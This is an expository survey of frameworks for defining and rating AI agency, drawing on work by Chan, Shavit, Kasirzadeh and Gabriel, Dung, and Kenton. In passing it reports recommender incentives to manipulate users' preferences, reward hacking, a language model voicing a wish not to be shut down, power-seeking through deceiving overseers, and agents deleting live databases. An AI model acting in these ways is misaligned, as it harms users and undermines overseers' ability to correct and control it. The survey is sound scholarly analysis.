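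Their fullest example is social media. By 2023, Meta, YouTube and Spotify had deployed recommendation systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and learns to collect as much reward as it can over time. Suppose the reward is engagement, measured by how long people keep using the site over several months. The company tells the system what to maximise but not how (underspecification). The system chooses what each person sees without a human editor (directness of impact). It behaves as if it were trying to raise a number, the engagement score (goal-directedness). It also learns to choose today's recommendations partly for their effect on what the user does later (long-term planning).

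Such a system can raise engagement by learning what people like or by changing it. Chan and colleagues cite three studies showing that recommenders with long time horizons have an incentive to alter users' preferences, beliefs and psychology. Even if no single recommendation looked harmful, the damage would build up over months and, on Facebook, across almost three billion users.

The prediction depends on all four characteristics. If engineers had written a fixed rule, such as showing the newest posts first, the system could not learn to manipulate users. A human editor reviewing the recommendations might notice them drifting. Without a measured objective, nothing would reward the drift. A system rewarded only for the next click would seem to gain little from changing what someone wants next month. This last point is less certain, because one of the three studies, by Krueger and colleagues,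 also concerns simple predictive algorithms, which under some training procedures can shift users' interests instead of getting better at predicting them.

All this is evidence of an incentive, which is weaker than evidence of harm. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that studies disagree about many of the harms attributed to social media, such as political polarisation and poor mental health, and that many of these harms do not involve algorithms trained over long horizons. They also note that measuring manipulation by recommenders in actual use remained an open problem. They base their case for caution on the size of the platforms.

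Chan et al. also expect increasingly agentic systems to change who has power. Separate groups might each hand over some decisions, too few to cause concern, until nobody could follow the reasons behind the overall plan. Or power might become concentrated among the few companies that can afford to train the largest models. Both outcomes could happen because a system that needs less human intervention can take over more important work.

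Some harms may be impossible to list in advance. A program trained to score points in a boat-racing video game left the course and circled forever, scoring highly without finishing the race. Chan and colleagues think this kind of failure, called reward hacking, could be very damaging in finance or health care. They also share Ngo's concern about intermediate goals such as acquiring money. They cite an experiment in which more reinforcement learning made a language model more likely to express a wish for wealth or not to be shut down. They treat this as a reason for caution but add that expressing a desire to pursue a goal is different from pursuing it.

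The freedom that makes these systems hard to predict is also a reason to build them. AlphaGo's 37th move in one game against the Go champion Lee Sedol seemed confusing at the time, but AlphaGo won the match. Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that a system free to choose its own methods may find better ones than people would. This freedom also saves labour, so companies that deploy more agentic systems will probably make more money than their competitors, and armies may feel forced to keep up with one another. Chan and colleagues claimed only that training larger models with more data would make systems appreciably more agentic even without a breakthrough, not that much more agentic systems would arrive soon. The task lengths that METR has measured since then suggest that they were right that systems would become more agentic, though perhaps too cautious about how quickly.

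### Why people stay responsible

Some writers call AI agency a myth. They argue that describing a system as an agent hides the decisions of the people behind it and the often exploitative labour it depends on. Chan and colleagues agree about these problems but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that people who believe a machine cannot have agency will not recognise when they are giving up their own agency to one.

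Their main reply is that a system can be agentic, as judged by the four characteristics, without moral responsibility shifting from people to the system. The law already treats some human agents in a similar way, since an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. They also argue that the blame should not stop at individual developers, because economic incentives and company culture affect what developers do.

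The comparison with employers is weaker than it seems because a program, unlike an employee, can't share the blame, so any blame that the people escape falls on nobody. Negligence also usually means that the employer should have known better, whereas Chan and colleagues emphasise how easily these systems lead to outcomes that nobody foresaw. They insist that people are still responsible, but they say little about how to divide responsibility among developers, companies and users.

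Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues address that problem in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper OpenAI published in December 2023. They argue that at least one person or organisation should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agentic system causes, because people who will have to answer for a harm have an incentive to prevent it.

Shavit and colleagues imagine a user outside Japan who tells an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The company that developed the model could have made it more reliable, and the company that deployed the assistant could have required approval for purchases. The user could have refused to let the assistant spend money, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent. Each can blame the others. Shavit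 and colleagues therefore propose seven practices as a starting point for an agreed baseline, including human approval for important actions, records that users can read, and a reliable way to switch the system off. After an accident, such a baseline would make it easier to see who had failed to meet it.

### One definition in four parts

Like Chan and colleagues, whom they cite, Shavit and colleagues see no clear line between agents and other AI systems. But they define the quantity that varies, agenticness, as the degree to which a system "can adaptably achieve complex goals in complex ...". OpenAI's 2023 call for research proposals, *Research into Agentic AI Systems*, uses the same definition.

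Shavit and colleagues divide it into four components and illustrate each with a comparison:

- Goal complexity: how challenging the system's goal would be for a human, and how wide a range of goals the system could achieve. A goal may include standards of reliability, speed and safety. A system that correctly answers analytical questions about programming and law has more goal complexity than one that only labels each question as "law" or "programming".
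- Environmental complexity: how complex the environments are in which the system can achieve the goal. They may cross several domains, involve many parties, last a long time or require outside tools. A program that plays any board game expertly rates higher than one that plays only chess.
- Adaptability: how well the system reacts to novel or unexpected circumstances. A customer-service program that follows fixed rules is less adaptable than a human representative, who can handle a request that nobody has made before.
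- Independent execution: how far the system can reliably achieve its goals with limited human intervention or supervision. A car that can drive itself under certain circumstances rates higher than one that a person must drive all the time.

The components come from the wording of the sentence. "Adaptably" gives adaptability, "limited direct supervision" gives independent execution, and the two uses of "complex" give the other two. All four are involved in another of the paper's examples, in which someone asks an assistant for help baking a chocolate cake that evening. The assistant has to work out the ingredients, find shops that sell them, and arrange delivery along with a printed recipe. It deals with several businesses, may find that a shop has run out of cocoa, and does most of this without checking with the user.

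Developers can increase different components of agency in different ways. According to Shavit and colleagues, letting a language model run code helps with independent execution, and letting it browse the web helps with adaptability.

### What Shavit and colleagues keep separate

Shavit and colleagues distinguish agenticness from several traits that people may associate with agents. A highly agentic system doesn't have to be conscious, have moral status, or be self-motivated, and they generally have in mind systems that pursue goals set by humans. It also doesn't have to look or act like a human, though people may be more likely to see it as agentic if it does. Nor does it need a body, and they consider many digital systems more agentic than most robots.

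These exclusions make sense for a paper about accountability, since the assistant that bought the plane ticket cost its user the same amount whether or not it had experiences. But Shavit and colleagues also conceptually distinguish agenticness from a system's performance on a given task and from the generality of its capabilities, and these two exclusions are harder to reconcile with their own components of agenticness.

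Generality seems to be part of the definition already. Goal complexity depends partly on how wide a range of goals a system can achieve, and environmental complexity depends partly on whether it can work across domains. The program that plays any board game differs from the chess program mainly by being more general. Its generality may count toward both kinds of complexity, because each new game brings a new environment and a new way of winning.

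The same is true of performance, though less obviously. Independent execution requires a system to achieve its goals "reliably", and the board-game program must play "expertly". If two assistants can attempt the same errands but one usually fails, the other is more agentic under the definition.

Shavit and colleagues offer a partial reply, saying that improvements in performance and generality may "unlock" a system's ability to act as an agent in certain contexts. This treats generality as a cause of agenticness rather than part of it. A model might know a great deal about law, medicine and chemistry and still be unable to finish any practical task by itself. Giving it tools could make it much more agentic without teaching it anything new. This is plausible, but the way they word goal complexity includes the range of goals a system can achieve, so that range is part of the measure of agenticness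 as well as a cause of it.

A better defence is that two things can be distinct and still overlap. A person's wealth is not the same as the value of their house, but the house counts towards their wealth. Similarly, some generality could count towards agenticness, along with adaptability and independence. This removes the contradiction, but it also means that measuring agenticness in this sense requires measuring some generality. A study of which of the two does more harm would therefore partly compare generality with itself.

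One could also fix the definition by limiting goal complexity to how difficult a goal is and rating breadth separately. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, later made generality a separate dimension. The example about law and programming would still work, since answering a legal question is harder than recognising one.

The problem does little damage to the white paper itself. In a footnote, Shavit and colleagues acknowledge that people define agents in various ways, and say that many or all of their practices apply under many of the alternative definitions. This seems right, since an assistant that can spend money needs an approval step and an off switch whether or not breadth counts towards its agenticness. But the footnote's point applies only to the practices, and other people have borrowed the definition without them. Bent reports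 that a nonprofit advocacy group adopted it under the name "agenticity", and that public policy writers have already cited the group's version. Anyone who wants to compare systems by their agenticness has to decide how to treat breadth.

### How the two lists differ

Bent treats the two lists as frameworks that overlap a good deal, and pairs independent execution with directness of impact and goal complexity with long-term planning. The first two are close, but the baking assistant shows how they differ. When it bought the ticket, no person acted between its decision and the payment, so its impact was direct. But an assistant that often made such mistakes would rate low on independent execution, because it would not reliably achieve its goals. Directness of impact is therefore a better measure of how much damage a system could do unsupervised, while independent execution better measures how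 useful it would be. The second pair matches less closely, because answering a hard legal question may not require a long series of decisions, so a system could have high goal complexity and do little long-term planning.

The remaining items on the two lists don't match. Chan and colleagues treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree, while Shavit and colleagues assume that an agentic system can be modelled as having goals, including the goal of following instructions. Shavit and colleagues mention underspecification only in their opening description of agentic systems, whose behaviour nobody has specified in advance, and don't include it among their four components. Chan and colleagues' list has no counterpart to environmental complexity, although it would have helped them with the factory robot.

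The lists also have different structures. Chan and colleagues name features that raise agency but don't define agency itself, so they could add a fifth feature without contradicting themselves. Their list is easy to extend but hard to test, because there is no definition to check a new feature against. Shavit and colleagues define a single degree first and then split it into parts. Readers can check each part against the definition and see that generality is a problem. But adding or dropping a part changes what "agenticness" means.

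*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) groups both papers with others and claims that their definitions mainly require a system to break a complex task into subtasks and carry it out with limited supervision. This summary matches both papers on supervision, but it leaves out adaptability and underspecification, and neither paper's list mentions subtasks.

Later users have also changed the lists to suit their own purposes. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a public survey of agentic systems, borrows Chan and colleagues' four characteristics and looks for systems that show a combination of them "to some significant degree". Its successor, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), draws on Chan and colleagues, among others, but requires a system to meet all of its agency criteria, including the ability to pursue a high-level objective such as "make money" through long-term planning. A strict requirement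 is understandable because an index has to decide which systems to include, but it brings back the yes-or-no question of whether a system is an agent, which Chan and colleagues had avoided.

*Validity Is What You Need* (2025) calls OpenAI's definition useful before proposing one based on business use. However, it counts retraining a model as adaptability, whereas Shavit and colleagues meant how a system copes with surprises. OpenAI now uses a much shorter definition, which Lassiter and Bent report in *Defining AI Agents* (2026): "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Of the earlier definition's four components, only independent execution clearly remains, and the new definition no longer mentions degrees.

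## Agency as a profile without a total: Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, and Dung

Shavit and colleagues divided agenticness into four components but still treated it as a single quantity. Two systems with about the same agenticness could cause quite different harms. A chatbot can give bad advice on almost any subject, but usually does harm only if somebody acts on it. A driverless car can kill a pedestrian directly, though it works in a much narrower domain. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate each dimension of agency and report the profile without a total, as does Dung (2025) in *Understanding Artificial Agency*.

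Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want to help regulators and developers match safeguards to systems, while Dung, a philosopher, wants to compare artificial agents with one another and with animals. Both profiles include autonomy and efficacy, but the words mean different things in each.

### Four dimensions from seven definitions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel released a preprint in April 2025, and *Nature* published a later version in August 2026 as *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance*. The Living Library, a website that collects governance research, reproduces the published abstract, which lists the same four dimensions as the preprint.

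The preprint begins with seven definitions of an agent that computer scientists wrote between 1995 and 2024. The loosest, from Russell and Norvig's textbook, covers almost anything that senses its environment and acts on it. Franklin and Graesser's requires an agent to pursue its own agenda, and Wooldridge's requires it to act autonomously to meet its design objectives. The other four date from 2023 and 2024. One describes simulated characters who cook breakfast, go to work and plan the next day. Another, from Shavit and colleagues, describes systems that keep contributing towards goals over a long period, although nobody specified their behaviour in advance.

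Kasirzadeh and Gabriel take four "core constitutive properties" from these definitions. They combine all four in their own characterisation of AI agents as able to perform "increasingly complex and impactful goal-directed action across multiple domains ...". "Complex" corresponds to goal complexity, "impactful" to efficacy, "multiple domains" to generality, and "limited external control" to autonomy.

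Of the four properties, efficacy has the best support from the seven definitions, most of which mention acting on an environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call autonomy a key property of all seven, but Russell and Norvig's definition requires only that the agent acts, which a thermostat does too. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also cite that definition's mention of acting on the environment as evidence that agents have goals. The definitions that do mention goals disagree about whether the goals must take a long time to reach. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel resolve this with their own argument that the complexity of the goals is what matters.

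Generality has the weakest support, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel admit that not every definition mentions it. They find a high degree of it in Shavit and colleagues' phrase about behaviour that nobody specified in advance. But that phrase concerns how much freedom a system has, and a chess program chooses its own moves without being general. The dimension seems to come mainly from the debate over AGI, which they also discuss. Generality still removes the overlap in Shavit and colleagues' definition, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel could have defended including it by saying that breadth matters for governance.

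### The levels

Each dimension has six levels, from 0 to 5. For three of the dimensions, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the levels directly. (The principal is whoever directs the system, usually a person or group but sometimes another AI.)

| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Pursues no goal | Performs no task in any domain |
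| 1 | Does a single task by itself | Pursues one goal fairly directly | Masters one task, such as one game |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take over | Pursues one goal through a more complex sequence of actions | Masters closely related tasks, such as board games |
| 3 | Does most tasks but needs the principal's input on critical decisions | Breaks a goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Works in several domains that need different abilities |
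| 4 | Does all tasks by itself in certain circumstances | Balances and sequences many subgoals, some of them hard | Works in most domains of human thought |
| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight | Also generates its own goals without limit and interprets vague ones | Does every cognitive task that humans do |

The autonomy levels adapt the SAE levels for cars, and Wilson and colleagues' complaint that such scales merge several abilities applies to them too. Up to level 3, a system rises by doing more of its tasks alone. It reaches level 4 if it can do all of them alone in some circumstances. Wilson and colleagues' factory-floor robot therefore seems to reach level 4, while an assistant that works anywhere but asks about critical decisions stays at level 3. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* borrows Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definition of an agent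 but treats autonomy itself as having several dimensions, including self-direction and self-sufficiency.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not consider full autonomy a desirable goal, because the principal loses control. They make an exception for a system that can affect only a sealed-off environment, has limited capabilities and reliably uses them as people intend. This exception is probably their best reason for keeping the dimensions separate, because it means that the acceptable level of autonomy depends on the system's efficacy. For example, running without oversight is safe for a program that plays a simulated game but not for one that runs a power station.

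Kasirzadeh and Gabriel illustrate goal complexity by contrasting turning off a light, their simplest example, with finding a life partner or choosing the right interest rate for a national economy. They compare a goal to a maze, which gets harder with more steps, more choices at each junction and more things to do at once. Competing aims also add complexity, as when a drone searching an area must cover as much ground as possible while saving energy and avoiding hazards.

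They suggest several ways to measure this dimension. One is to measure how much time or how many steps people need for the tasks a system can complete, which is close to METR's approach. Another is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest possible description of a goal and the conditions for achieving it. These two measures can give very different results. For example, the rules of Go and the instruction to win fit on a page, but people take years to learn to play well.

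### How the matrix sets efficacy

Efficacy depends on causal impact and on the environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish four grades of causal impact. At the lowest grade, a system only observes. Constrained impact is typically small, local and temporary, intermediate impact is substantial and lasting, and comprehensive impact is close to full control.

They also distinguish three types of environment:

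- Simulated: the system acts inside a simulation with fixed boundaries, which its operators can often reset.
- Mediated: it can affect the outside world, but only through people who interpret its output, make decisions or act on it.
- Physical: it acts on material objects without a person in between, and the results may be irreversible.

The efficacy level comes from a matrix of the two:

| Causal impact | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
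|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

A robot that can make only small changes to a room thus gets level 3, the same as a program with intermediate influence through people. Level 5 is for systems such as fully autonomous humanoid robots or the controllers of critical infrastructure. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the levels rules of thumb for use before deployment, and say the relative weight of the environments may need adjusting for particular uses.

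The matrix has no column for the environments where many current agents work. To explain why efficacy matters, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial adviser program that only recommends trades with one that carries out trades worth millions of dollars. The adviser belongs in the mediated column, but the trading program doesn't fit any column, because nobody can reset the market, no person stands between the program and the trade, and a trade is not a material object. They have the same difficulty with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model that they rate with tools attached. They place it mainly in a mediated environment, then add that it can shape the world more directly by operating other software.

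That kind of direct action is becoming more common. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 tools that developers had published for AI agents between November 2024 and February 2026. Some tools only let an agent read or analyse data, while others let it act, for example by editing files, sending emails or moving money. Stein estimated from downloads that the action tools' share of use rose from 27% to 65% over those months, though downloads don't show whether agents called the tools. Stein also reports that deployed agents have deleted live databases by mistake. A separate column for digital environments would cover most of these cases, but someone would have to decide whether digital effects, such as deleting a hospital's records, deserve a lower level than physical ones, such as knocking over a chair.

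Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also suggest empowerment as a possible measure of causal impact. Empowerment is how much an agent's actions can influence what it senses later. On a scale from 0 to 1, a system that only observes would score near 0. Constrained impact would extend up to about a third, intermediate impact from there to two thirds, and comprehensive impact from there to 1. The measure would miss effects that don't change what the system later senses. For example, a program that sends a million fraudulent emails and never reads the replies does a lot of damage but hardly changes its own later input.

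### Four example profiles

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate four systems to illustrate the method. All four were old or ageing by the time *Nature* published the paper, so the ratings are useful as examples of the reasoning but are a poor guide to what AI agents can do now.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
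| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Waymo, a driverless car, scores 4 for autonomy because it chooses routes and avoids obstacles without a human driver, although people monitor it remotely and it may ask them for help in unusual situations. It also scores 4 for efficacy because it acts directly on the physical world and nobody can undo a collision. Its score for goal complexity is 4 as well, because its main goal is to reach a destination safely and it must balance speed, safety and comfort while following traffic rules. It scores only 2 for generality because all its tasks are part of driving.

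ChatGPT-3.5, the original chatbot without tools, is less autonomous because a person has to start each task and check the answer. Its efficacy is 2 because it can influence what people think and decide but can't act online or in the physical world without them. It gets 3 for generality because it can translate, give advice and find information, among other things. It also gets 3 for goal complexity because it answers complicated requests sensibly.

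That last rating is hard to reconcile with AlphaGo's. Level 3 requires a system to break a complex goal into subgoals, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say ChatGPT-3.5 lacked the reasoning to do this when goals were complex enough. AlphaGo, which looked many moves ahead, gets only 2 because it had the single goal of winning. Systems seem to score higher for handling many kinds of request than for planning extensively towards one goal, so the goal complexity ratings may still partly measure breadth.

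The profiles still show differences that a general label would hide. AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy, yet AlphaGo could affect nothing beyond the board. Claude and Waymo have the same goal complexity, but a safety inspector could list in advance most of what a car might be asked to do and couldn't do the same for a general assistant with a web browser. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that each dimension raises its own question for governance: how closely people need to supervise a system, how much harm it could do, how hard it is to check that it is pursuing the right goal, and how many parts of society a failure could reach.

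### How a profile changes

A profile describes a model in a particular set-up, so it can change while the model stays the same. According to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, tools can greatly increase what a system can do, and access to outside knowledge can raise its goal complexity by letting it update its picture of the world. Memory also raises goal complexity, because it lets the system carry out plans that last longer than one session. Better reasoning can raise both goal complexity and autonomy, because the system gets past more obstacles without help.

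Stein separates the causes more strictly. Tools determine an agent's action space, the set of actions it can take. The agent's configuration determines its autonomy, so Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, becomes more autonomous when a user switches off its requests for permission. Goal complexity depends on the model and its memory, "not on its tools". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel seem closer to the truth about goal complexity, at least for tools that supply knowledge, since a model that can look up a train timetable can make plans that would otherwise fail. But Stein's division is useful to an inspector, who could check the permission settings, tools and model separately.

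Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also say that building an agent into a service with hundreds of millions of users causes "dramatic spikes in efficacy". But their matrix has no entry for the number of users, so ChatGPT-3.5 would get a 2 whether it had ten users or a hundred million. They mention in a footnote that the matrix could add scale, speed and reversibility.

Because profiles change, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend reassessing agents regularly for each deployment. They leave open when a modified agent becomes a different agent that needs a new profile, which they say is also a problem in software licensing. They also leave most of the measurement to others. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which drew on their account among others, had to turn some of it into practical criteria. It required at least level 3 autonomy, which they call intermediate. For goal complexity, it looked for a system that could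 reliably make three tool calls without step-by-step instructions. Compilers can check this from public documents, but it is a low threshold for a dimension whose examples include running a country's monetary policy.

### Dung's five dimensions

Dung modelled his account on similar ones for animals, in which researchers describe several dimensions of consciousness or empathy instead of asking whether a species has it. His five dimensions have no numbered levels, but for most of them he describes a minimal form and a more demanding one.

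**Goal-directedness.** A system is minimally goal-directed if it aims for certain states in many kinds of situation and tries to maintain them despite disturbances. Dung uses Dennett's intentional stance to decide which goals a system has. A bacterium qualifies because it reliably avoids harmful substances, but a pocket calculator doesn't, because there is no state it keeps seeking.

The demanding form depends on how the system chooses. The system must represent how valuable each outcome is separately from how likely an action is to produce it, and use both to find the action with the highest expected value. A system that acts from habit has only learned which actions tend to work in which situations. Psychologists can tell the two apart in animals by teaching a rat to press a lever for food, making the food unpleasant, and seeing whether the rat presses less before it has learned that pressing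 is no longer rewarding.

**Autonomy.** A minimally autonomous system can start its own behaviour. Animals can do this, and so can video game characters that keep acting without a prompt, but ChatGPT responds only when a user prompts it. A highly autonomous system also relies more on what it has learned than on what its designer built in, and it can acquire goals that nobody intended it to have. Cats are highly autonomous in this sense because they develop new preferences during their lives.

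**Efficacy** is what Chan and colleagues call directness of impact. A system has no efficacy if a person must carry out everything it suggests. Its efficacy is low if a person supervises and corrects it as it acts, or if it acts only in a virtual world. Its efficacy is high if it can successfully act on the physical world without human help or monitoring.

**Planning.** Dung borrows Chan and colleagues' definition of planning but applies it to what a system can do rather than what people designed or trained it to do, which avoids the problem of abilities that nobody built in on purpose. A planner must also value some outcomes as steps towards others, and must have learned to do so, so an animal that stored food purely by instinct would not count. Dung's examples of minimal planners are scrub jays and systems trained by reinforcement learning, which learn to give up an immediate reward for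 a larger total.

**Intentionality**, for Dung, means acting for reasons. The philosopher Patrick Butlin has argued that some reinforcement learning systems already do this, because they represent facts that count in favour of their actions and choose accordingly. Dung replies that this shows only the demanding form of goal-directedness. He holds that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, then endorse or revise them. The beliefs must be separate from its desires, combine flexibly with one another, represent things and their properties, and respond to new evidence. Dung leaves open whether a simpler system could also act for reasons.

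Dung holds that a system without minimal goal-directedness is not an agent at all, even if it is a robot that moves around randomly on its own.

Dung uses the words "autonomy" and "efficacy" differently from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, which can mislead anyone who compares the two accounts. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT without tools a 2 on both, while Dung says it has neither. For autonomy, they consider how much direction it needs during a task, and he considers who started it. For efficacy, they count its influence on readers, and he excludes any effect that needs a person to bring it about. Dung accepts that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving their eyes, therefore have less agency than others, although they may rate highly on everything else. Under his definition, a robot vacuum cleaner seems to have high efficacy, as would a machine that ran a chemical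 plant unaided. This definition is reasonable for judging whether a system needs anyone's help to affect the world, but it is little use for estimating how much damage the system could do.

Dung says he assumes that each dimension is unified, but this is doubtful for autonomy. A language model fails the minimal test because it starts nothing by itself, yet it meets part of the demanding one because it has arguably learned nearly everything it can do.

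### Why a profile tells more than a verdict

Dung's main argument for profiles is that they are more informative. If we treat agency as all-or-nothing, and attribute it either only to humans or to nearly all animals and AI systems, we can't describe how a bacterium differs from a dog, or a chess program from a robot. Saying that agents can pursue goals doesn't help much unless we also explain what this ability involves.

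A set of ratings can also show that system A has more agency than system B, if A rates at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. If each rates higher on a different dimension, neither has more agency, and a fair comparison has to list the dimensions on which each is ahead. By this rule, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools has more agency than ChatGPT-3.5 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings, but it can't be ranked against Waymo. A profile can also show that something isn't an agent, if that thing fails the minimal test for goal-directedness.

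This shows that a profile contains more information than a verdict, but it doesn't show that the profile should have these five dimensions, since adding memory or speech would make it even more informative. Dung limits the list with other requirements. An account should be faithful to how scientists and philosophers already use the word, and earlier work has linked each of the five to agency. It should pick out something other than intelligence or sentience (the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences). It should also allow for agents that did not evolve and have no biological brain, and be precise enough for researchers to study.

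Dung gives some idea of what evidence would meet the last requirement. AlphaGo simulates possible continuations of a game, which shows that it can plan to some extent. A chatbot that can't carry knowledge from one conversation to the next is severely limited in long-term planning. These indicators are sensible, but they establish little more than whether a system can plan to some extent or not much. Dung doesn't rate any system on all five dimensions.

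He also declines to say whether the account describes what agency really is or is just a useful way to talk about it. The argument from usefulness works either way, though someone who thinks agency has a real nature may want more evidence than usefulness.

### Moral status and power-seeking

Dung applies the account to two ethical questions. The first is whether an AI could have moral status, meaning that people would have obligations to it for its own sake. On the dominant view, moral status depends on sentience. Several philosophers suspect that some form of agency would be enough even without consciousness. Dung doesn't take a side, but he thinks the dimensions help specify which form that would be.

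Minimal goal-directedness would be necessary, because a system that prefers nothing has no interests based on agency. It wouldn't be sufficient, since a bacterium's preferences may not matter to it in any morally relevant way. A system that can plan also has interests in the future. Death is arguably bad partly because it defeats long-term goals, so a system with such goals might have a stronger claim not to be destroyed, if its interests count at all. Dung considers the intentionality dimension the best candidate for what makes them count. A being that reflects on its wants and endorses them has come to care about its own interests, and that may be why they begin to matter.

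The other question, Ngo's, is which systems might seek power over people. Dung agrees that a system without goals won't systematically accumulate power, and that one unable to carry out long plans is unlikely to gain much. But he adds autonomy and efficacy, which are not on Ngo's list of cognitive traits and bear more on whether anyone could stop a system than on whether it would try to gain power. If an AI depends on people to prompt it or carry out its suggestions, they can stop doing so once they notice that it is working against them.

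Dung takes only limited comfort from this. People might deliberately use a dependent system to suppress or kill others. The system might deceive the people it depends on, so they wouldn't know to stop. It might also find ways to become more autonomous and efficacious. Users can make the same change by attaching tools, and Stein's figures suggest they increasingly do. Dung's description of language models as mere tools that act only when prompted fits the chatbots of 2023 much better than the agents people use now.

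Dung leaves open whether acting for reasons makes a system more or less dangerous. A system that can revise its goals may be harder to predict and control, but some philosophers have argued that a reflective system would be less prone to dangerous power-seeking.

### Whether agents need mental states

Many philosophers hold that an agent must act on mental states such as beliefs and desires. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't require an AI agent to have humanlike mental states. They give the example of a robot that crosses a room and does complicated things there without humanlike beliefs about the room.

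They place Dung among the philosophers who base agency on mental states. Campedelli instead groups him with Floridi and Sanders, who judge agency by what observers can see a system do. Each description fits part of Dung's account. He holds that minimal goal-directedness doesn't require beliefs and that a system without intentionality can still be an agent, though beliefs and reflection can increase a system's agency. He doesn't insist that these beliefs exactly match human ones, and none of his five dimensions requires consciousness by definition.

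The choice suits each account's purpose. A regulator deciding how closely to watch a driverless car has little reason to ask whether the car reflects on its motives, and would have trouble finding out. That question matters to someone asking whether the car could be wronged, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four ratings offer that person almost no help. If engineers discovered that a Waymo car had beliefs about the road and could reflect on them, its profile would stay at 4, 4, 4 and 2 unless its driving changed.

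## The case for one definition instead of a list

A critic of lists could accept every rating so far and still ask why these dimensions belong together. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel took their four dimensions from seven definitions, and Dung chose his five partly because earlier writers had linked each of them to agency. This shows what people associate with the word, but it doesn't explain how autonomy and generality are related or why neither list includes memory.

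It is also unclear what would show that an item doesn't belong on a list. Anyone who wants to remove normative alignment from Wissuchek and Zschech's list, for example, needs an idea of agency that doesn't come from the list itself. New kinds of system raise the same problem. Suppose a hundred small trading programs together keep a price where their owner wants it, though none of them plans anything. A list written for chatbots and driverless cars doesn't settle whether to rate each program or the whole group.

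Ngo and Shavit et al. offer partial answers. Each of Ngo's six traits supplies a step in an argument about power, but that argument explains why the traits are dangerous together, which is not quite the same as explaining why they amount to agency. Shavit et al. take their components from a single sentence, but that sentence is itself a short list.

### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy (its rule for what to do in each situation) if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its price to make a profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. A definition based only on what a system actually does might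 count the rock as an agent.

Kenton and colleagues discuss a simple example, a thermostat. Suppose it turns on a heater whenever the room is below 20 degrees.

1. Choose the variables. Here they are the position of the switch and the temperature of the room.
2. Identify what determines each variable, which Kenton and colleagues call its mechanism. The thermostat's rule determines the position of the switch, and the heater's effect on the room determines the temperature.
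3. Change the second mechanism by replacing the heater with a machine that cools the room.
4. See whether the first mechanism changes in response. It doesn't, because the thermostat goes on switching the machine on in a cold room and makes the room colder. By itself, then, the thermostat is not an agent.
5. Repeat the test with the designer included. A designer who had known about the cooling machine would probably have built the thermostat to work the other way round. The thermostat together with the process that created it is therefore an agent.

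Two more checks identify the goal. If the switch were disconnected from the machine, the designer would have no reason to prefer one rule to another, which shows that they chose the rule for its effects. If the temperature no longer affected anyone's comfort, a designer who still adapted the rule to the machine would want warmth for its own sake; otherwise, they wanted it only as a means to comfort.

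For most systems trained by reinforcement learning, Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. The finished program usually isn't an agent, because its policy no longer changes. They consider this an insight, since simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. Language models may be an exception. Kenton and colleagues point out that people are easy to test because a tester can tell them in words what has changed, and the same is now possible with a language model. If a user tells an assistant that the "delete" and "archive" buttons have swapped places, and it changes which one it presses, it seems to pass the test without any help from its makers.

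The test needs a good deal of information:

- a set of variables, each of which the experimenter can measure and change;
- among them, the system's goal, or a step towards it that matters enough to affect the system's behaviour;
- changes to the world that alter which policy is best;
- some way for the system to find out about those changes.

The procedure may still find agents that aren't there. Kenton and colleagues prove that it gives the right answer only under further assumptions, including that every agent does what is best for it in every situation and that no agents share a goal. When they apply the procedure to a human and a robot helper who want the same thing, it merges the two into one agent.

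The definition can still correct mistakes in safety analysis. Recommendation systems may push people towards extreme views because people with those views click more predictably. Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding a system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks, and concluded that the system would then have no incentive to change anyone's opinions. Kenton and colleagues considered the case where engineers build the model of the user from records of how people reacted to past recommendations. A change in how people's opinions shift would then change the model, which would change what the system recommends. By their test, such a system is still influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

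### Measuring goal-directedness

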